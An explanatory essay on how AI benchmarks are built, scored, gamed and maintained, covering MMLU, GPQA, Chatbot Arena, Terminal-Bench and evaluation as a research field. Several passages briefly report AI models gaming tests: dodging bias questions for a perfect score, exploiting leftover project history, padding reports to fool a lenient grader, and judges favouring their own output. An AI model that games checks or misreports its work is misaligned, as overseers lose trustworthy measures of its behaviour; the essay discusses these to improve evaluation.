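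The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, co-written by MMLU's first author, Dan Hendrycks, suggests why so few benchmarks become popular. Success depends on many factors, such as ease of use, cost and a connection to a real problem, and they combine more like a product than a sum. If six factors each score 0.9 out of 1, their product is 0.53. If one of them falls to 0.1, the average is still 0.77, but the product is 0.06. An excellent set of questions can therefore fail to become popular because the software is awkward to install.

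Commercial competition also affects which tests become popular. Communications of the ACM's *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering* conjectures that machine-learning researchers prefer large, automatically scored benchmarks with scores they can work to raise, while software engineers need tests close to a particular product. These product-specific tests are often small because people must select the tasks by hand, and some need a complex set-up. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025), a review of about 100 studies, concludes that competition often puts record scores ahead of wider social concerns.

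### Scoring the benchmarks themselves

In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the quality of benchmarks regardless of their popularity. They drew up 46 good practices from the literature and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users. A benchmark gets 15 points for following a practice fully, 10 for following it partly, 5 if its makers only mention it, and 0 otherwise. At least two reviewers scored each of 24 benchmarks and then had to agree on its scores. The researchers consider an average of 10 reasonably good.

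Sixteen of the benchmarks were for foundation models, the general-purpose kind that includes language models. Their average scores show where makers spend their effort.

| Stage | Examples of the practices | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Define the ability, involve experts, report human and chance scores | 10.6 |
| Implementation | Release working code and a script that reproduces the results | 5.5 |
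| Documentation | Explain the metric, the limitations and the licence | 10.3 |
| Maintenance | Keep the code working, name a contact person | 9.1 |

Of the 24 benchmarks, 17 came without an easy-to-use script for reproducing the first published results, and another four had a script for only some of those results. For 14, the makers neither ran the same model several times nor reported any uncertainty. Fixing these omissions takes little work compared with writing new questions.

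MMLU got the lowest score, 5.5, and GPQA got 11.0. Yet the announcements of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality. The British government's Inspect framework also includes both, which worries Reuel and colleagues because governments increasingly use evaluations in regulation.

A score of 5.5 doesn't prove that MMLU's questions are bad. The 46 practices have equal weight, so comments in the code count as much as a validated grader. The reviewers also counted only what a benchmark's makers had released. Most people run MMLU through other people's software, so a missing script lowers the benchmark's score but doesn't slow its users much. Reuel and colleagues did not try to judge construct validity, because that would take experts in each subject. They admit that a developer could raise a benchmark's score by following the easy practices,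 but argue that the benchmark would still be better than one that followed none. That is probably true, but *BetterBench* still assesses how carefully a benchmark was made more than how well it measures what it is meant to.

In early October, Epoch AI announced in *The Epoch Brief* that it would publish Benchmark Reviews, which give verdicts on individual benchmarks (Stewart, 2026). Two weeks later, it reported a new batch in the same publication (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). One benchmark was "Verified", three were "Flawed", and four others had too little public information for a verdict.

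### Quality and popularity compared

The following table places some well-known tests as they stood in about 2024, when developers were still reporting most of them.

| | Widely used | Less widely used |
|---|---|---|
| **Measures well** | GPQA | BIG-Bench, HELM |
| **Measures badly** | MMLU | Natural Questions |

MMLU is the clearest example of a popular benchmark, since Wei says almost all papers on language models use it. Errors in its answer key have turned up gradually. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 of its questions to twelve models from three companies, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The researchers could determine the correct answer to 63 of these questions, and the key was wrong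 on all 63.

Unanimous disagreement with the answer key finds only some of the errors. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had corrected 85 of the keys in the same set, and all twelve models had disagreed with only 34 of the original keys, or 40%. The other 29 errors found through unanimous disagreement were new. If this method also catches about 40% of the errors that the review didn't cover, there are about 72 of those, which brings the total to about 157, or 2.9% of the questions. These errors could account for about two-fifths of the failures of a model that scores 93%.

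MMLU is in the bottom row mainly because people read its score as a measure of general knowledge or even intelligence, although a small trained model could beat random guessing when shown only the answer options, without the questions. Wrong answer keys alone would not put it there, because a test with a few random errors can still rank models correctly.

GPQA belongs in the top row because specialists wrote its questions and its makers removed many of the flawed ones before publication. Its makers were also among the few to add an identifier that helps developers keep the questions out of training data. But GPQA is less precise than MMLU. Its main set has only 448 questions, and its scores vary about seven times as much between runs. The scores also depend on the prompt, which is why Wei finds GPQA hard to use. He advises having at least 1,000 examples, and by that standard MMLU is the better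 test. GPQA still seems the better measurement, because its users can calculate the noise and allow for it, but no calculation could have shown them which answers in MMLU's key were wrong. Despite its good design, GPQA did not stay useful for long, because the best models scored above 90% by the end of 2025.

BIG-Bench contains more than 200 tasks from some 450 contributors. Wei calls it one of his favourite evaluations and says it provided a lot of signal, but it was "a great pain to run". Some tasks needed a model's probabilities and others needed written answers, so users had to set up two kinds of software. There were also many tasks, and some had too many examples.

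BIG-Bench Hard offers a rough test of whether the work of running BIG-Bench limited its adoption. Wei and others published 23 of the original tasks as a smaller set that took much less work to run, and the developers of Claude, Gemini and Llama all went on to use it. The comparison is imperfect because Wei and others chose tasks on which models still did worse than the average person, which also made the smaller set more interesting. BIG-Bench also suffered from contamination. OpenAI left it out of its GPT-4 results after finding parts of it in the model's training data, an omission discussed in Latent Space's *Benchmarks 101*. BIG-Bench's creators had put an identifier in the files to prevent this, but they could not force anyone to filter by it.

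HELM is a less certain case. Stanford's researchers ran 30 models under the same conditions, which was very valuable because some prominent models had no test in common at the time. Wei praises them for evaluating other people's models and publicising the results, but thinks the first version had far too many metrics and subsets for people to understand.

For the last cell, the only evidence is that one expert, Wei, stopped using Natural Questions because it contained wrong answers. The benchmark had been popular before that, and other experts may not share his view. Tests that were always bad and never popular are hard to document because experts don't audit tests that nobody uses.

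A benchmark can stay popular after it stops being good. SWE-bench Verified was good in 2024 and bad by early 2026, but it was popular at both times. This lag matters beyond publicity because OpenAI uses coding evaluations in deciding whether a model is safe to release.

### Does an evaluation need a single number?

Wei says a single-number metric is critical for an evaluation, and he can't think of a great evaluation without one. HELM instead tried to measure seven qualities for each of 16 core uses, such as answering questions and summarising. The qualities were accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Measuring all seven was meant to show trade-offs that accuracy alone would conceal.

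A small example shows what is at stake. Suppose model A answers 90% of ordinary questions correctly, but only 70% of questions with spelling mistakes, while model B gets 84% and 80%. If accuracy has weight $w$ and robustness has weight $1-w$, A leads when

$$90w + 70(1-w) > 84w + 80(1-w)$$

that is, when $w$ is above 0.625. Anyone who publishes one number has chosen $w$, usually without saying why. A company that edits typed contracts and one that answers hurried customers should choose differently.

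Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports an overall score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On the software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164, so a company choosing a coding model by the overall index would have picked the one that scored lower at coding. Small gaps on the index are also unreliable. By late October, Mantell and Stewart reported a score of 166 for Fable 5.1, a change as large as the lead Lee had reported.

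Wei's claim is a strong explanation of why evaluations get adopted. People can remember one number, put it in a headline and train towards it, and few will study a table with dozens of columns. The claim is partly circular as evidence about how well an evaluation measures something, since he counts evaluations as great largely because people use them. For some qualities, a model can also do well on any single number without having the quality. Anthropic found, for example, that models had earned a perfect bias score by not answering the questions.

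A benchmark can report both a main score and the subscores behind it. MMLU's main score, for example, is an average over 57 subjects. Benchmark makers should publish the subscores and explain how they weight them, and buyers should start from the subscores.

### Low scores at launch

Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, advises people to make scores on a new benchmark as low as possible at launch. Konwinski (2024), in *AI benchmarks should be like unit tests*, compares this approach to the way programmers sometimes write a test for a feature before the feature itself, so that the test fails until the work is done. A benchmark that today's best models fail can direct research in the same way. His example was SWE-bench, where the leading system then scored 12.5%.

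Low scores also attract attention. ProgramBench, which asks agents to produce whole programs, launched with every leading model at 0%. Shortly afterwards, the host of Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks* mentioned in an interview with ProgramBench co-creator John Yang that a GPT model had already scored above zero that week.

shash42 objects that the launch score is the wrong thing to minimise. What matters is whether the test stays hard once people try to raise the score by any means available, including better prompts, a better harness and training. The first version of ARC-AGI, for example, was famous as a test of reasoning, but the paper *ARC Is a Vision Problem* treated its puzzles as images and showed that reasoning was not really necessary.

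Some test-writers want to know how a model performs without special prompts. shash42 argues that a developer can train a model to behave as though it always had the helpful prompt, so that it scores higher even without one. A benchmark was never hard if a few lines of instructions are enough to bring scores near the ceiling.

Another problem with aiming for low scores is that broken tasks also produce them. When OpenAI removed unfair tasks from SWE-bench, GPT-4o's score roughly doubled. If a low launch score were the only measure of quality, this repair would have made the benchmark worse. Anyone who follows Press's advice should therefore have to show that a competent person can pass each task.

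Press and shash42 disagree less than they seem to. According to shash42, Press's guide does warn about the effects of optimising for a benchmark, but in a section of extra guidelines that readers tend to overlook. Removing shortcuts also makes a test last longer, which is presumably what someone who launches a benchmark at 5% wants. Where the two aims conflict, shash42 has the better argument, because a launch score measures only one week's models in one set-up. Even so, a valid test shouldn't stay hard for ever. Scores should rise if models acquire the ability being tested, as long as acquiring it is the easiest way to raise them.

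### Rankings by vote

A ranking by human preference avoids the answer key altogether. Visitors to Chatbot Arena may ask anything, and the site turns their votes into ratings like those of chess players. If two models have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted chance that A wins a vote, leaving ties aside, is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means that A should win 64% of the time, and a lead of 20 points means 53%.

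Wei sees the generality of such rankings as both a strength and a danger. They give a single number for a wide range of requests, and averaging many votes reduces the noise. But nobody knows exactly what the number measures, since voters may reward style and feel as well as correctness. If two models are right equally often but one wins 60% of the votes because its replies are longer and better formatted, the formula will put it about 70 points ahead.

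To correct for this, the site's operators have since 2024 estimated how much length and formatting affect the votes, and they can subtract that effect from the ratings. The correction is imperfect because extra length sometimes makes an answer better. It also can't remove the influence of charm or flattery.

In 2025 critics turned to how the site treated developers. Singh and colleagues, who revealed Meta's private tests of 27 versions, also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. More data helps a developer learn what visitors ask and what they prefer. Meta had also entered a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and differed from its public release.

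The operators answered that any developer may submit as many models for testing as it likes, so those that submit fewer are not treated unfairly. They also saw no sense in publishing scores for models that the public couldn't use. After the Llama 4 episode, they changed their rules and said that Meta should have made clear what it had entered.

Their reply answers part of the criticism. If the site keeps collecting votes after a release, a version that looked best in private testing through luck will gradually lose that advantage in its rating. But equal permission to test many versions is little help to a small group that can't afford to train 27 of them, and more votes won't remove the advantage of tuning a model to please these particular voters. The ranking remains good evidence of what the site's visitors like, which is useful to a company with similar customers, but it is poor evidence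 of which model gives correct answers when a layperson can't check them.

Wei notices that engineers from product backgrounds tend to treat such rankings as the gold standard, while people with doctorates care more about maths, code and physics. A benchmark's popularity therefore depends partly on the backgrounds of the people judging it.

### Two models that tied

In November 2026, Epoch AI compared models' benchmark scores with the grades its staff gave them by hand on Epoch's own tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the hand-graded tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models tested met the standard that Epoch sets for employees.

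The percentages are shares of a list of requirements. In the October round of the same project, Hong and colleagues pointed out that a score of 65% doesn't mean the work is 65% automated, partly because models may satisfy the easier requirements first. Fable 5.1, for instance, had many examples of Epoch's style to follow but still produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a simple one. The models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment.

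Under an all-or-nothing rule, the leading models in Epoch's October round would have received very different scores, close to zero, because none of the work was acceptable as it stood. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes, uses such a rule. It gives an agent credit for a freelance project only if human judges find the result at least as good as a paid professional's.

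Epoch also drops tasks that models have mastered. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. This keeps the test difficult, but the average then leaves out work that models can already do.

The November study is good evidence that two models can tie on an index and differ in usefulness to a particular employer, but much weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 is the better worker in general. The October round had only 11 tasks. If the November round had the same number, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average gap would have a standard error of 7.5 points. With so few tasks, the 95% interval would run from about zero to 34.

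Other people's tasks can also reverse the ranking of models. Kan and colleagues put GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, although they consider it bad at software engineering. GDPx covers different work from Epoch's tasks, so both results can be right. Epoch's tasks also can't show how well a model would suit an organisation that has a different house style or tolerates more errors than Epoch does.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports similar evidence from coding, where maintainers rejected many AI-written fixes that had passed the tests. METR adds that the comparison with human programmers is unequal, because the models had one attempt and programmers usually revise their work after feedback. It recommends treating benchmarks as one piece of evidence about what AI can do in practice.

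### Questions to put to any benchmark

1. What will you decide with the score, and does the decision depend on the ranking or on the score itself?
2. If someone trained a model on thousands of similar tasks until it scored 90%, what would it still be unable to do?
3. What do a random guesser, an agent that does nothing and a competent person score?
4. Who checked the answer key, and did they look at questions where several strong models agree with one another against it?
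5. How large a difference between two models could be due to chance?
6. Which prompt, harness and time limit produced the published score, and can an outsider reproduce it?
7. Did any of the models under test help to write the tasks or grade the answers? Researchers who compare methods in bioinformatics warn against building the reference answers with the methods under test.
8. Which tasks did the makers discard, and why?
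9. Who chose to publish this result, and which other results did they have?
10. Is there an audit trail? Ganhotra would want it to include the hidden requirements that the tests assume and the checks for leaked answers.
11. Who will repair the benchmark when someone finds a fault, and who will announce that it is time to stop using it?

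## Is designing evaluations a research field of its own?

Evaluation design includes repairing benchmarks when users find faults and deciding when to retire them. To be a research field, it needs questions that training research does not answer, methods for answering them, results that build on one another, and a way to make a career of the work. It now has most of these, though much of this is only a few years old. The rewards are the weak point, because companies seem to pay for far more training tasks than tests.

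### Questions and methods

In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2026) ask what a model's score estimates, whereas someone training the model asks how to raise it. The textbook, written at Stanford and tied to a course there, treats a model's ability as a hidden quantity that evaluators infer from its answers.

Evaluation design begins with validity, which raises a problem that more data can't solve. Models that are good at arithmetic also tend to be good at physics problems. This may be because one general ability lies behind both, or because arithmetic helps with physics, and both explanations can predict the same table of scores. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change one skill, for instance by training a model on arithmetic alone, and see whether the other improves.

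Most of the field's methods come from other disciplines. Besides item response theory, researchers use mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules that still work when everyone pursues their own interests. Evaluators need it because developers optimise for published scores. Truong and Koyejo admit that the field has produced many results but "comparatively little theory".

A second book, Moritz Hardt's 376-page *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), appeared in October. According to Agenda Bookshop's description, Hardt finds that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, not the evaluation of any single model.

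According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, his group found that when annotators are unreliable, it is better for benchmarking to collect one label per question. Test-writers often collect several labels for each question instead and take the majority.

Suppose a team can afford 3,000 labels for yes-or-no questions, and each label has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the team labels 3,000 questions once, random errors shrink the measured gap between two models to 60% of its true size. If it labels 1,000 questions three times, the majority is wrong only 10.4% of the time, so the gap shrinks to 79%. But with a third as many questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{3}$ times as large. The gap relative to the noise is therefore proportional to

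$$0.60 \quad\text{(one label)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.79}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.46 \quad\text{(three labels)}$$

The single labels separate the models about 30% better. This works only if the errors are random and new questions cost little compared with labels. It would not have helped SWE-bench, whose unfair tests consistently favoured one kind of solution. The single labels also distort the scores more, so a team that needs an accurate score should still pay for better labels.

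### A common record

Researchers can build on earlier scores only if they know how others obtained them. Published MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, an older model from Meta, include both 63.7 and 48.8, and the difference came from the evaluation harness. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the EvalEval Coalition's shared format for results, which would record such differences. Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI host the coalition, according to EvalEval's *Introducing Evaluation Cards*.

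Each record in the format describes one run of an evaluation. It lists the source of the result, whether the model's developer or an outsider ran the test, the model and how the evaluator accessed it, the settings, and how to read the metric. For example, a score of 0.31 may be good on a toxicity test but is poor on a coding test. The record can also include every prompt and answer. Contributors can't overwrite old records, so both LLaMA scores stay in the collection, along with the reason they differ.

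By May 2026 the collection held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. These numbers are a better measure of its size than of its usefulness. Batzner and colleagues made few fields compulsory to avoid excluding old results, and if a record lacks the prompt or settings, researchers can't tell from it why its score differs from another.

### A place to publish

In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, opened a Datasets and Benchmarks Track for work that often didn't fit among papers on new algorithms. Submissions to the track rose from 987 in 2023 to 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025 (NeurIPS, *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs*, 2025). The main programme received 21,575 in 2025, about eleven times as many as the track (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee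 Chairs*, 2025).

For 2026, NeurIPS renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks Track the Evaluations and Datasets Track and called evaluation "a scientific object in its own right". A paper can now critique an existing benchmark or try to reproduce its results, and it doesn't have to introduce a model or beat an earlier score. In 2025, 84% of the accepted papers introduced new datasets, so the organisers are asking researchers to study tests as well as produce them. This is good evidence that evaluation has become a subject of research. But the track also accepts work on training data and reinforcement learning environments (automatically graded tasks whose grades serve as rewards in training), so even this track doesn't separate testing from training.

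The track's reviewers have trouble telling good work from bad. The chairs explain that a dataset paper is seldom plainly incorrect and that its value depends on what later researchers do with it. Reviewers' scores therefore tend to be high and close together, and the chairs also had senior reviewers rank the papers. In a survey afterwards, 11% of the 155 respondents had relied on the papers without looking at the datasets, which left them little chance of finding a wrong answer key. The true share may be higher, because only about 6% of the track's 2,680 reviewers responded, and they were probably the more diligent ones.

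### Who does the work

At Anthropic, dedicated evaluation teams own the infrastructure, while domain experts and product teams write most of the tasks and run the evaluations. The company tried several arrangements and found this one the most effective, because the people closest to the users know best what counts as success.

In a software company with an honesty test, the central team would maintain the harness, start each attempt in a clean environment and work out how many tasks the test needs. A support engineer who has seen which false reports made customers lose a day's work would write the tasks. Similarly, in medical trials, statisticians design the comparison and doctors decide what counts as recovery. So only part of evaluation design needs a specialist in evaluation, and the rest needs specialists in the test's subject, such as law or accounting.

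Governments employ evaluators too. Lambert lists Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, among the established harnesses, and says the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has documented ways in which agents cheat on tests. Both are useful to other evaluators, including those at the companies whose models the institutes examine.

### The same code for training and testing

Prime Intellect, a company that makes software for training models, builds an environment from a set of prompts, a harness and scoring rules. An evaluation of an agent has the same parts, so Prime Intellect calls the two "the same abstraction" and runs both from one definition. NVIDIA's *Environments* describes the same arrangement. Lambert counts more than 2,500 environments in Prime Intellect's public collection that also serve as evaluations.

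Because of this, an improvement to evaluation can also help training, and vice versa. For example, Anthropic noticed that Claude had an unfair advantage on some internal tests because it looked through the project history left over from its earlier attempts. Clearing the history between attempts makes the test fairer, and in training it stops the model from earning rewards for copying.

Writing benchmarks and writing training tasks also need similar people. For a newsletter published by Epoch AI, Barber and Denain collected the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and at startups that build environments. One researcher said that the best people to write training tasks are probably those who create benchmarks that others use. A founder said that knowledge of the subject and skill at prompting matter more for this work than machine-learning skills.

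Even so, trainers and evaluators need somewhat different tasks. A common training method compares several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if all of them pass or all of them fail. Several interviewees therefore wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%. At 2%, the chance of at least one success is 73% in 64 attempts but only 15% in eight. One researcher suggested that trainers might discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. An evaluator would keep many such tasks as a regression test.

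### What has to stay separate

Even if training and testing share code, the test needs tasks the model has not trained on. How different those tasks should be depends on the claim. For an agent that is supposed to work on any website, the evaluator should hold out whole websites, because new tasks on familiar sites would show only that the agent had learned those sites. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a study of 17 agent benchmarks in which seven had no held-out set and five held out tasks that were too similar to the rest, leaving only five that could support the claims people based on them.

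The people who write an evaluation should also be independent of the developers whose models it scores. A product team can learn a lot from running its own evaluation, but it also decides which failures count, and it has a deadline. Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks, states that "scientists, not model developers or data vendors" decide what counts as scientific ability. The best model on its first leaderboard, Claude Opus 5, solved 30% of the tasks. The benchmark's makers say they hope developers will build better research assistants by working towards it. They can still judge the results fairly, as long as they don't gain when one company's model wins.

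Finally, an evaluation needs a grader with different weaknesses from the one used in training. If an agent is trained with a script that passes any report containing "failed", it may learn to put that word in every report. It would then score 100% on a test that uses the same script, but an engineer who read 50 of the reports would notice the problem.

Training can still work despite a little gaming if the gaming seldom succeeds and honest work earns more reward. Engineers can also fix the grader and train again, although Barber and Denain's interviewees still named resistance to gaming as the most important quality of a training task. An evaluation that has to show something is rare can tolerate much less gaming. If an agent's reports are false 4% of the time, and three-quarters of the false ones fool the grader, the measured rate will be 1%.

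### Terminal-Bench and its successors

Terminal-Bench shows how quickly a test can change what developers train on. Version 2.0 appeared in November 2025 with 89 tasks, and the best agents solved less than 65% of them (Merrill et al., *Terminal-Bench*, 2026). The Terminal-Bench team released it with Harbor, a program for running such tasks, partly because agent developers had asked how to improve their agents as well as evaluate them (Terminal-Bench, 2025).

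Training tasks of the same kind soon followed. In January 2026 Gandhi, Garg and colleagues objected in *Endless Terminals* that existing terminal benchmarks "were built for evaluation, not training", and generated 3,255 training tasks. In June *Tmax* added 13,565 more. Its 9-billion-parameter model got the best score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 of any open model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The same training recipe also raised scores on SWE-bench Verified and the AIME mathematics competition, so the models had learned more than the format of Terminal-Bench.

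Version 2.0 did not stay useful for long. The best score on 4 June was 73.2%, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026). Vals AI, which tests models independently, no longer runs the benchmark on new models because it considers it saturated. The best score is well below the ceiling, but with 89 tasks its standard error is 4.7 points, the same as the gap between first and third place, so the benchmark no longer distinguished the leading models well.

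The benchmark's makers had already asked for harder tasks in March, according to Terminal-Bench's *News*. Version 3.0 was live by 23 July, when Romero Calvo, He and colleagues (2026) announced it in *TERMINAL-BENCH 3.0*. According to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, version 3.0 had 74 tasks and version 4.0, which was out by the end of August, had 66. Terminal-Bench's makers say they removed tasks that all the latest models solved five times out of five, and repaired 19 others.

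Removing tasks that every model passes lowers every score. A model that solved 30 of the 74 tasks (41%) would solve 22 of the remaining 66 (33%), even though the model itself hasn't changed. To prevent confusion, the makers now number versions the way programmers number software. When the first digit changes, evaluators have to run their models again.

Meanwhile, developers kept producing training data. *Terminal-Universe* (September 2026) rebuilt 37,300 environments from recordings of agents at work and used them to raise a Qwen model's score by 11.9 points. It measured the gain on version 2.1 of the benchmark, which the benchmark's makers had replaced two months earlier.

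The test's effect on training is visible in the open projects but can only be inferred for the leading commercial models, whose developers keep such choices secret. Those models may instead have become better at terminal work because customers wanted it.

### What the work pays

Wei complained that making evaluations is "usually not rewarded as much as modeling work". At NeurIPS, at least, evaluation papers are now about as likely to be accepted as other papers. In 2024 the datasets track accepted 25.3% of submissions and the main programme 25.8%. But the organisers were deliberately bringing the track into line with the main programme, so the similar rates don't show that researchers value the papers equally. In the 2025 survey a quarter of the authors thought the reviewing needed improvement, and some of them complained that reviewers cared more about new methods than practical impact.

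There is plenty of money for people who can write tasks and graders. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. Their interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. At those prices, a 1,000-task evaluation would cost $200,000 to $2 million, which few university groups could afford.

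Most of that money pays for training. An employee of one startup estimated that customers ask for training environments 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarks. This is one person's impression, but it is consistent with the prices. Two founders said that a developer pays four to five times as much for exclusive use of an environment. A skilled task-writer therefore has a strong reason to sell to a single company and publish nothing, which leaves other researchers unable to learn from the work or check it.

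Batzner and colleagues call evaluation infrastructure a public good, something everyone needs but nobody has enough reason to build alone. They offer major contributors co-authorship, which matters to academics but is a small reward compared with a laboratory contract.

### Can models take over?

When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, its investigator agents could run the tests and study the surrounding code, which helped them distinguish a missing requirement from one that a programmer could work out. The agents' findings overlapped with the engineers' in 74% of cases. OpenAI says checks this thorough were too expensive to run on a whole benchmark until recently.

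But nobody gave the 445 tasks that passed the automatic filter the same in-depth review, so the audit can't show how many broken tasks the filter missed. Engineers could estimate that number with little work by checking a random sample. If all 50 tasks in a sample were sound, OpenAI could be 95% confident that no more than about 6% of the 445 were broken.

Models can also write whole sets of tasks. In *Endless Terminals*, a pipeline does this without human labels. It generates a task description, builds the software environment and repairs it until it works, then writes tests that check whether an agent has completed the task. OpenAI's model o3 attempts each task, and the pipeline keeps the ones o3 can solve. The resulting tasks have all the parts of an evaluation, although Gandhi and colleagues use them for training.

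It would have two weaknesses as a test of the strongest models. It leaves out every task that o3 could not solve, which an evaluator would need to measure abilities beyond o3's. And o3's success, like a reference solution, shows only that the tests accept one answer. Wei, writing when GPT-4 was a leading model, thought that model-written evaluations were fine for quick experiments and for detecting large improvements, but he would not have relied on them for anything important. His view now looks too cautious for software, since an agent can run the code and test its own work, but it is still reasonable for work that no program can check.

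At Anthropic, people and models write evaluations together. A salesperson or product manager who knows what customers need can choose what to test, then use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to turn a case into an evaluation task without having to program.

Grading is harder to hand over to models because, as Hardt warns, they tend to favour their own output. Truong and Koyejo note that a judge with a systematic bias can still be perfectly consistent, so checks of its reliability won't reveal the bias. Suppose two agents write equally good reports, and a judge built on one of them picks that agent's reports 55% of the time. After 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is half a percentage point, and the false lead looks certain. Evaluators could detect the bias by having people judge a few hundred of the same pairs, or by using a second judge from another company and checking whether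 the other agent then leads.
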